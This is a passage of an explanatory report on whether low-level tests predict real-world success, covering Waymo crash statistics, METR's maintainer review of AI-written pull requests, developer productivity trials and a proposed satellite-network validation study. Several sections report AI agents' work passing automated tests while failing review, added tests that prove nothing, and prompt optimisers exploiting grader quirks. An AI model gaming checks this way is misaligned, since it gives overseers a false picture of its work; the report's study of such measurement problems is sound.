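| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. With so few crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

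In this fleet, the rate of the more common injury crashes correctly indicated that serious ones would be rarer too, but understated the difference. Data from one fleet can't show how well the same prediction would work for another company.

The company did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal regulators require, and it publishes the data so that others can check the results. It raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The comparison excludes freeways, and the five areas get little snow.

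Waymo's early crash results have predicted its later ones well. In an analysis of its first 56.7 million miles, the company reported reductions in injury crashes that have barely changed since.

| Injury crashes | First 56.7 million miles | All 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| At intersections | 96% | 96% |
| With pedestrians | 92% | 93% |
| With cyclists | 82% | 86% |
| With motorcyclists | 82% | 82% |

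The early miles make up only about a fifth of the distance in the later totals. If the cars had been no safer than human drivers at intersections after those early miles, the total reduction would have dropped to about 20%.

These early figures came from complete journeys on public roads. Waymo tests each software version before release, partly in simulation, and checks it against fixed criteria. The good record on the road supports the assurance claim for this process as a whole. It doesn't show which tests were responsible or provide evidence for the warning claim, because versions that failed the tests never carried passengers.

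Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the company's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes on the road is consistent with these results, but its cars have driven too few miles to check the forecast for fatal crashes.

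### Code that passes its tests

In open-source software, a programmer proposes a change in a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Automated tests are a low-effort substitute for their judgement. SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark for coding agents, consists of 500 real problems from such projects and scores each solution by running tests on it.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 pull requests by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025. The pull requests addressed 95 problems, and 265 of the 296 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for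 the maintainers' inconsistency.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score, or 35 points without the adjustment. Maintainers also reviewed 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid ones for only one problem. Failing the tests was thus much stronger evidence about a solution's quality than passing them.

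OpenAI points out that tests can also be too strict, because programmers often write them to check one particular solution. Such tests seem to have been rare in METR's small sample.

Some of the rejected code was badly written or ignored the project's standards, which the tests didn't measure. Some broke other parts of the software or didn't solve the problem. The test results also didn't reflect differences in code quality between models. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5's code was substantially worse.

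Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the code. METR thinks that better instructions or feedback could fix many of the problems. So although the test scores overestimated acceptance, the result does not show that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Newer models may also do better.

Passing tests predicts success better for some kinds of work than for others. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined 387 AI pull requests that changed build code, the instructions for assembling a program from its parts. Developers merged 61% of them, usually right after the automated checks passed and without editing the code.

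Acceptance is itself only a surrogate for whether the code works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that coding agents had written to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. Nine brought no significant improvement or made the software slower. In most of the fixes that included tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the change helped.

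Tests of the code alone also leave out human factors that affect whether a change is accepted. Reviewers treat the same test result differently depending on who wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers about routine clean-ups that had passed the automated checks, and 86% were willing to accept one without further explanation if it came from a person, compared with 74% if it came from an AI. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), which covers 8,106 proposed fixes, found that timing and the project's way of working also affected whether developers merged them.

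### METR's trials with developers

Companies buy coding tools so that their developers will get more done. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI use for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they had expected to work faster. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves, so a large time saving seemed likely. But the benchmark doesn't count the time people spend instructing a model and checking its work. It is also a poor measure of how much a model helps someone who already knows the code well.

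METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. If AI halved the time for 40% of tasks and made no difference to the rest, it would save 20% overall. But if developers held back three-quarters of the tasks where it helps, the trial would measure a saving of only 7%. The lower pay, \$50 an hour instead of \$150, may have made people more selective. Developers who ran several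 agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

AI can increase the speed of work more than its value. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much time AI saved them and how much more value they created with it. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive display in an hour instead of days, but might never have thought it worth building by hand.

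## How to design a study that would test the claim

A programme's ordinary records are poor evidence of whether low-level tests predict mission success, because people act on the test results before the mission. They drop the systems that score badly, repair others and keep changing the rest. A study has to prevent these effects or correct for them, and it needs more independent systems than most programmes have.

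### Systems that never reach the mission

Low-level tests exist partly to keep bad systems out of missions. A researcher who compares scores with mission results therefore sees only the systems that scored well enough, and this narrower range of scores weakens the correlation. If $r$ is the correlation among all systems and the survivors' scores keep a fraction $u$ of the original spread (the standard deviation), the correlation among the survivors is

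$$\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If the true correlation is 0.7 and only half the spread in test scores remains, the researcher would find a correlation of about 0.44. The test is as good as before, but the sample is missing the systems it would have separated most clearly. Selection by outcome has a similar effect, according to *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017). For example, a network that its owners cancel after one bad mission leaves almost no mission record.

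Researchers can run the formula in reverse to estimate the correlation among all systems, but they have to know how much of the spread is missing. If they assume the survivors have kept half of the spread when they have actually kept 80%, they will correct a correlation of 0.44 to 0.70 instead of 0.52. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that psychologists had systematically overcorrected in this way and that hiring tests predict job performance considerably less well than they had thought.

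Even an accurate correction can give the wrong figure for a particular decision. *Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of a graduate admissions test, argues that corrected figures make a test look more useful for making decisions than it is. A developer screening all the early prototypes of a satellite network needs the correlation among all of them, 0.7, but a buyer choosing among finalists needs the correlation among the finalists, 0.44.

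Letting some systems that fail the low-level tests fly missions anyway is better than correcting for their absence. This is cheap and harmless in a simulator. In physical trials, testers could fly a random sample of low scorers on missions where failure isn't dangerous.

### Warnings that lead to repairs

A correct warning looks false if someone acts on it. Suppose a low-level test flags 100 versions of a system, 80 of which would fail their missions, and engineers repair 60 of those 80. Only 20 of the flagged versions then fail, so the test appears to have been right about 20% of them instead of 80%.

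*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in hospitals. If a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure and doctors prevent it, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. The models that lead to the most successful treatment may therefore look the least accurate. Conversely, if doctors withhold a treatment from patients with poor predicted survival, more of those patients die and the forecast looks right. A satellite programme could similarly make low test scores look predictive by assigning its least experienced crews to the network with the lowest scores.

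One way to avoid both problems is a silent trial, in which a program makes predictions about real patients but the doctors treating them can't see the predictions. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a program that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants will need surgery for a blocked kidney. Its AUROC was 0.90 on the original test data but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The main cause was the way the new image files had been processed and saved. Converting them to the original format raised the AUROC to about 0.85, and a retrained version scored 0.91 in a second silent trial. The first trial showed, without putting any patient at risk, that the program's score on the low-level test did not carry over to real use.

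Hiding forecasts doesn't stop people from acting on other information. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a program that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness, while officials kept allocating help as usual. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. But 12 people on the list had received rental assistance under the existing system, so the program may have correctly identified more than 22 people at risk.

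Analysts can try to allow for such help afterward. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) suggests dropping people from the analysis once their treatment departs from the one under study, and giving more weight to similar people who remain. For engineered systems, this would mean dropping versions once they are repaired and giving more weight to similar unrepaired ones. The method fails if engineers repaired every version of a certain kind or chose what to repair using unrecorded information.

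Engineers can keep an unrepaired copy of the system that took the low-level test and run it in simulated missions, while the repaired version goes on the real mission. They can also plant known faults in the simulated system and leave them unrepaired. Both methods show what would have happened without the repair, though their accuracy depends on how realistic the simulator is. Neither requires anyone to withhold a warning about a dangerous fault.

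Whether warnings improve missions is a separate question. To answer it, researchers would have to give the warnings to some randomly chosen programmes and not to others, as Balcarcel and colleagues suggest for hospital units.

### Counting independent systems

The number of systems largely determines how precisely a study can measure the correlation. The table shows the 95% interval around a measured correlation of 0.7, using the same approximation as for the eight driving planners.

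| Independent systems | Interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.62 to 0.76 |

With ten systems, the data are consistent with both a nearly useless indicator and an excellent one. Flying each system 20 times gives 200 mission results but still only ten systems. An analyst who treated the 200 results as separate systems would wrongly report the narrow interval in the last row instead of the wide one in the first.

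Running repeated missions with each network reduces the effect of chance on its measured success rate, which would otherwise weaken the correlation with low-level test scores. In an illustrative group of networks, the average success rate is 60% and the true success rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If a test score has a correlation of 0.7 with the true rates, its correlation with the measured rates would be only about 0.21 with one mission per network, 0.57 with 20 and 0.67 with 100.

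Researchers can correct for this noise with Charles Spearman's 1904 formula. They divide the measured correlation by the correlation between measured and true mission results, then by the correlation between measured and true results on the low-level test. In *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, Moss (2019) warns that the usual confidence intervals for the corrected figure are unreliable in small samples, and offers a more cautious method. Flying more missions makes the correction smaller, so the result depends less on it.

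Systems can also be too similar to count separately. Variants of one basic design share many of its strengths and faults. If there are $m$ variants of each design and the intraclass correlation between them is $c$, a group of $n$ variants provides about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)c}$$

independent ones. This formula is for estimating an average, so it is only a rough guide for correlations. With $c$ at 0.3, 200 variants from ten designs would count as about 30. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* gives an extreme case, in which two identical satellites swap places in orbit. Software that generates test cases may list this as a new configuration, although nothing has changed unless one of the satellites has learned something or suffered damage.

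### Indicators that fit known results

An indicator can also look good because someone chose it after seeing the mission results, or because the developers trained their systems on it. Researchers can prevent the first problem by choosing one indicator and one threshold before any mission takes place.

Training to the test is harder to prevent. Zeng and colleagues examined large reported gains from methods that improve AI agents by rewriting their instructions. Adding one sentence to the original instructions typically reproduced 90% of the gain. The sentence usually exploited a quirk of the scoring, such as a grader that accepted answers in only one format. After the researchers fixed the scoring, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. A study of low-level tests should therefore keep some test material secret. It should also include a few systems that their developers have deliberately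 tuned to the published material, to measure how much tuning weakens the tests' ability to predict mission success.

Systems that learn during missions create another difficulty because they change after being tested. The simplest remedy is to switch learning off for the main study. Researchers could leave it on in a second group of systems, repeat the low-level tests at fixed intervals, and link each forecast to a dated copy of the system.

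### A simulated study of the satellite network

The study has to start in simulation because launching hundreds of faulty satellite constellations would be too expensive. All the numbers in this design are illustrative.

Much of the simulator already exists. *Towards Realistic Earth-Observation Constellation Scheduling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) presents AEOS-Bench, a set of 16,410 scenarios with up to 50 satellites each. It simulates orbits, batteries, the time a satellite takes to turn, and what its sensor can see, and some scenarios use satellites absent from the training data. But its tasks are requests to photograph known places, so researchers would have to add ships, weather, cameras, image classifiers, messages between satellites, and operators. The scenarios also last only an hour. On unfamiliar satellites, two scheduling programs each completed about 35% of tasks, but one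 used half as much power. In a day-long mission, that difference could determine which network runs out of battery.

The study needs a definition of mission success before it starts. Here, a network succeeds if it reports a suspicious ship within two hours of its appearance, tracks it for the rest of the day without confusing it with another ship, and sends the operators at most 20 false alerts.

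Researchers would then build 40 design families that differ in their classifiers, their types of satellite, and whether a central controller or the satellites assign the work. Coding agents could write much of the software cheaply, but families written by one model might share its mistakes, so several models and human teams should contribute. Each family would have six variants, one with no planted faults and five with randomly chosen ones, for a total of 240 variants.

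There is a precedent for simulated faults in *Reinforcement Learning-enabled Satellite Constellation Reconfiguration and Retasking for Mission-Critical Applications* (2024), which simulates broken satellites in a GPS constellation and trains software to reassign the others. This study needs subtler faults as well:

- a classifier whose training data contained few small ships
- a blurred lens or a weak battery
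- errors in the position that a satellite calculates for a ship
- delayed or incomplete messages at the handover between satellites
- two parts that work separately but not together
- alerts that operators find hard to read

The mix of planted faults could decide the result, because component tests will look excellent if researchers plant only component faults and worthless if they plant only handover faults. Researchers could use Wright and Arnheim's satellite records to guide the mix. In those records, earlier tests should have caught 44% of the faults found in the vacuum chamber. The study should also report results for each kind of fault, so that others can recalculate the overall result for a different mix.

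Each frozen variant would first go through the low-level tests. These would measure the classifier's performance for different ship sizes and levels of cloud cover, and would also test the camera, battery, position estimates, scheduler and speed of each link. The tests would need to report more than averages, because errors can be concentrated in particular conditions. In the drone example by Seif and colleagues, most of the missed or misplaced objects were near the edges of the picture. That pattern could matter a lot when one satellite's view ends and another's begins.

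Every variant would then fly 50 missions, 40 in different scenarios and 10 that repeat some of those to measure run-to-run variance. The low-level tests must use different images and different random weather from those in the missions, so that easy conditions don't raise both scores. To choose the scenarios, researchers could use the difficulty measures in *EOS-Bench* (2026), another satellite-scheduling benchmark, which include how many opportunities there are to carry out each task and how often tasks conflict. They should keep some seas and weather patterns out of the data used to develop the forecast.

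The study would require 12,000 missions, too many for human operators, so a program would have to imitate their delays and mistakes in most of them, while trained staff would fly a small sample. The 2021 framework recommends giving each ground team several different scenarios so that researchers can separate the effect of the team's skill from that of the network's quality.

### Forecasts fixed in advance

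The researchers would develop a forecasting rule using both the low-level and mission results from 20 of the families. For the other 20, they would see only the low-level results. They would predict the success rate of each of the 120 variants and deposit the predictions with an outside body before any of those variants flew.

The rule could be a statistical model or a calculation from the network's structure. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses the second approach to examine whether component tests of AI agents can be combined into a correct forecast for a team. It calculates the team's chance of failure for each kind of task, allowing for failures that the agents share, then weights the results by how often each kind of task occurs. The researchers have to name one rule in advance as the main one.

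The study must hold out whole families of variants. If five variants of a design were in the development data and the sixth in the test data, the rule could predict the sixth's result from features specific to that design. Because variants in a family tend to have similar results, they also provide less information than independent systems. With an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the 120 held-out variants would count as about 48 independent ones, so a correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.82.

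The study should compare the low-level forecast with three simple alternatives. The first uses the average success rate of the development families as the forecast for every variant. The second is the judgement of experienced engineers who have read the design documents but not the test results. For the third, testers spend the low-level testing budget on a few early missions for each variant and forecast from the results, allowing for the small sample.

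Simulated missions cost almost nothing, so early missions would easily predict success better than low-level tests unless the researchers limited them to the number that the same budget would buy in real exercises. If a real exercise costs \$200,000 and a full set of low-level tests costs \$600,000, the researchers would run three early missions per variant. Those missions must be separate from the 50 that decide the outcome.

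An indicator's correlation with true success rates can be converted into a number of early missions. If $B$ is the variance between the systems' true success rates and $W$ is the average variance of a single mission's outcome for one system, the number that gives an equally good forecast is

$$k = \frac{r^2}{1 - r^2} \times \frac{W}{B}$$

The table applies this to the illustrative networks, whose success rates average 60% with a standard deviation of 15 points. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the forecast and the true success rate.

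| Correlation with true success | Typical error of forecast | Equivalent early missions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average rate for all) | 15 points | 0 |
| 0.44 | 13 points | 2 |
| 0.70 | 11 points | 9 |
| 0.90 | 7 points | 41 |

At the prices above, an indicator with a correlation of 0.7 would be clearly better value than three early missions, and one with a correlation of 0.44 would be slightly worse. An indicator becomes more valuable when the competing systems perform similarly, because it takes many missions to detect a small difference. If true success rates had a standard deviation of only 5 points, it would take 91 missions to match an indicator with a correlation of 0.7. However, the correlation would probably be lower among such similar systems.

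### Results that would count against the claim

The main analysis would compare the forecasts' typical error with each rival's, using only the held-out families. To calculate the uncertainty, analysts would repeatedly resample whole families at random, since resampling single missions would make the results look more precise than they are.

The study should also set limits for the separate claims. In the table, a network is inadequate if it succeeds in fewer than half of its missions. About a quarter of the networks would be inadequate with the illustrative success rates.

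| Claim | Measure | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Rank correlation with mission success | Whole 95% interval below 0.5 |
| Warning | Share of flagged variants that are inadequate | Whole interval below 50% |
| Assurance | Share of passed variants that are inadequate | Whole interval above 10% |
| Value for money | Typical error compared with early missions | Error no smaller at the same cost |

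An interval that includes the limit would leave the question open. This is most likely for the assurance claim because, as with component tests, 30 flawless results still allow a failure rate of almost 10%. If a forecast based on low-level tests was more accurate than one based on the average rate but less accurate than one based on the early missions, it would show that the tests predict mission success but are a poor use of money.

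Researchers should calculate the rank correlation twice, once for all held-out variants and once for only those that passed the low-level tests. The planted faults make the variants more diverse than the candidates in a real programme, which raises the first figure. The second figure is closer to the correlation a buyer would see.

The researchers can also use the planted faults to check whether low-level scores are a good guide to design changes. Each faulty variant has an otherwise identical version without planted faults, so they can compare the change in the low-level score with the change in mission success. If larger drops in the score don't go with larger drops in mission success, engineers shouldn't use the score to judge repairs, even if it ranks different designs well.

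### When to spend the budget on missions

If the forecast from component tests is 20 points too high because the tests leave out the handover, running more of them won't correct the error. For a network with a true success rate of 60%, an estimate from six missions has a typical error of 20 points, and an estimate from 20 missions has a typical error of 11. A team that already has plenty of component results should therefore run missions instead of more component tests when it suspects that failures come from interactions or operators, or when all the candidates score almost perfectly on the component tests.

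If the remaining uncertainty comes from one barely tested part, more tests of that part may be the better choice. *Bayesian Statistics* (2024), a guide for reliability engineers, describes a way to check. Engineers represent what they know about each part's reliability as a range of probabilities, draw thousands of values from each range, and combine them into a range for the whole system. They can then add hypothetical tests of one part, repeat the calculation, and see how much the system's range narrows. The method assumes that the parts are independent and that they behave in missions as they did in the tests.

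Early missions are not always available. According to the 2021 framework, some tests of the whole constellation may be possible only after launch, when engineers can no longer change most of the system. A less accurate indicator that gives warning before launch may then be more useful than an accurate mission trial afterward.

Teams can also combine cheap simulated trials of a system with expensive physical ones. Suppose a network succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated missions. The team repeats a random 30 of these physically, and the network succeeds in 60% of them, compared with 75% of the same 30 in simulation. The simulator was therefore 15 points too optimistic on these missions, so the best estimate of the network's physical success rate is 80% minus 15 points, or 65%. This is higher than the 60% physical result because the 30 missions were harder than average, judging by the network's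 lower success rate on them in simulation.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, calculated the largest possible benefit of such pairing. If $n$ is the number of expensive trials, $k$ the number of additional cheap ones and $\rho$ the correlation between paired results, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{V}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

where $V$ is the variance of a single expensive result. With a correlation of 0.7 and unlimited cheap trials, the variance falls to 51% of what the expensive trials alone would give, so 51 missions do the work of 100. With a correlation of 0.3, it still takes 91. This correlation is between results for one system in different conditions. An indicator that ranks systems well may have no such correlation, in which case it can't reduce the number of missions needed to measure any one system.

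The savings in practice were smaller. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) combined 60 physical trials of a robot arm with hundreds of simulated ones. The simulations saved more than 25% of the physical trials when the correlation between paired physical and simulated results was 0.72, more than 20% when it was 0.59, and none when it was close to zero. The savings fell short of the formula's limit, probably because the team used stricter confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of pairing for delicate robot tasks.

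### The physical check

A successful study in simulation would show that low-level tests predict the success of simulated missions. Checking whether they predict the success of real missions requires physical trials, and a recent experiment in orbit gives an idea of the scale and difficulties involved.

*In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues, 2026) describes software, run on the satellite CogniSAT-6, that finds ships in two images taken days apart and matches them by position and size. The team tested it on seven pairs of images on the ground and three in orbit. For one pair, taken near Port Said, the software at first found no correct matches because errors in the images' positions had led it to compare the wrong areas. The team removed the step that caused the problem, and the published score for that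 pair comes from the repaired version. A study of whether low-level tests predict mission success would have to use the original result instead.

The experiment also shows why the definition of success matters. A match counted as "valid" even if the software had paired two different ships of similar size in nearly the same place. For one pair of images, 92% of the matches were valid, but the ships' radio signals confirmed only 42% as the same ship. A network that must follow one suspicious ship would need the stricter measure.

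For the physical check, researchers could choose eight variants from the held-out families, four forecast to succeed in 80% of missions and four in 40%. Each would fly 15 missions in random order, using satellites that accept new software, or drones over a harbour if no satellite owner agrees. Researchers would use only the simulator to test faults that could damage the hardware. Several variants could analyse the same images to save money, but each would have to control the satellites for its own missions to keep the test closed-loop.

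If the forecasts were right, the two groups would succeed in about 48 and 24 of their 60 missions each. The difference between their success rates would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points from chance alone, and differences between variants would add to that. This check could show whether the forecasts are useful, but eight systems are too few to measure the correlation, since an observed value of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.94. The researchers should therefore also run each physical mission in simulation, with the same weather and traffic. If the two results often disagree, they would have to improve the simulator and repeat the main study before relying on its result.

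### Rechecking after the system changes

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every medical prediction program eventually stops being valid, because patients, treatments and ways of recording data change. The same applies to an indicator for a satellite network, which could stop being valid if the classifier is retrained, a camera is replaced, shipping routes change or operators receive new instructions. Changes to the low-level test also matter, as the image files in the silent trial showed.

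After each major change, engineers could plant a standard set of faults in the new version, then repeat the low-level tests and a batch of simulated missions. The indicator passes if it still detects the faults that make missions fail and does not flag the harmless ones. If it still ranks the versions correctly but its probabilities have become too high or too low, engineers can recalibrate it, but if it no longer ranks them correctly, they need a new indicator.

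Real missions provide a slower check. Suppose the forecast is 80% success, and the owners decide to investigate if 12 or fewer of the next 20 missions succeed. If the forecast is correct, they would investigate only 3% of the time. But if the true success rate had fallen to 60%, they would miss the drop about 42% of the time. To detect a drop of that size reliably, owners need to run more missions or rely partly on simulation.

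Engineers also have to account for people acting on the warnings. According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a program may be doing good even if it separates high-risk from low-risk patients less well after its introduction, because doctors have helped the patients it flagged. Engineers should therefore keep an unmodified copy of every version that triggers an alarm and fly it in simulation before judging whether the alarm was false.
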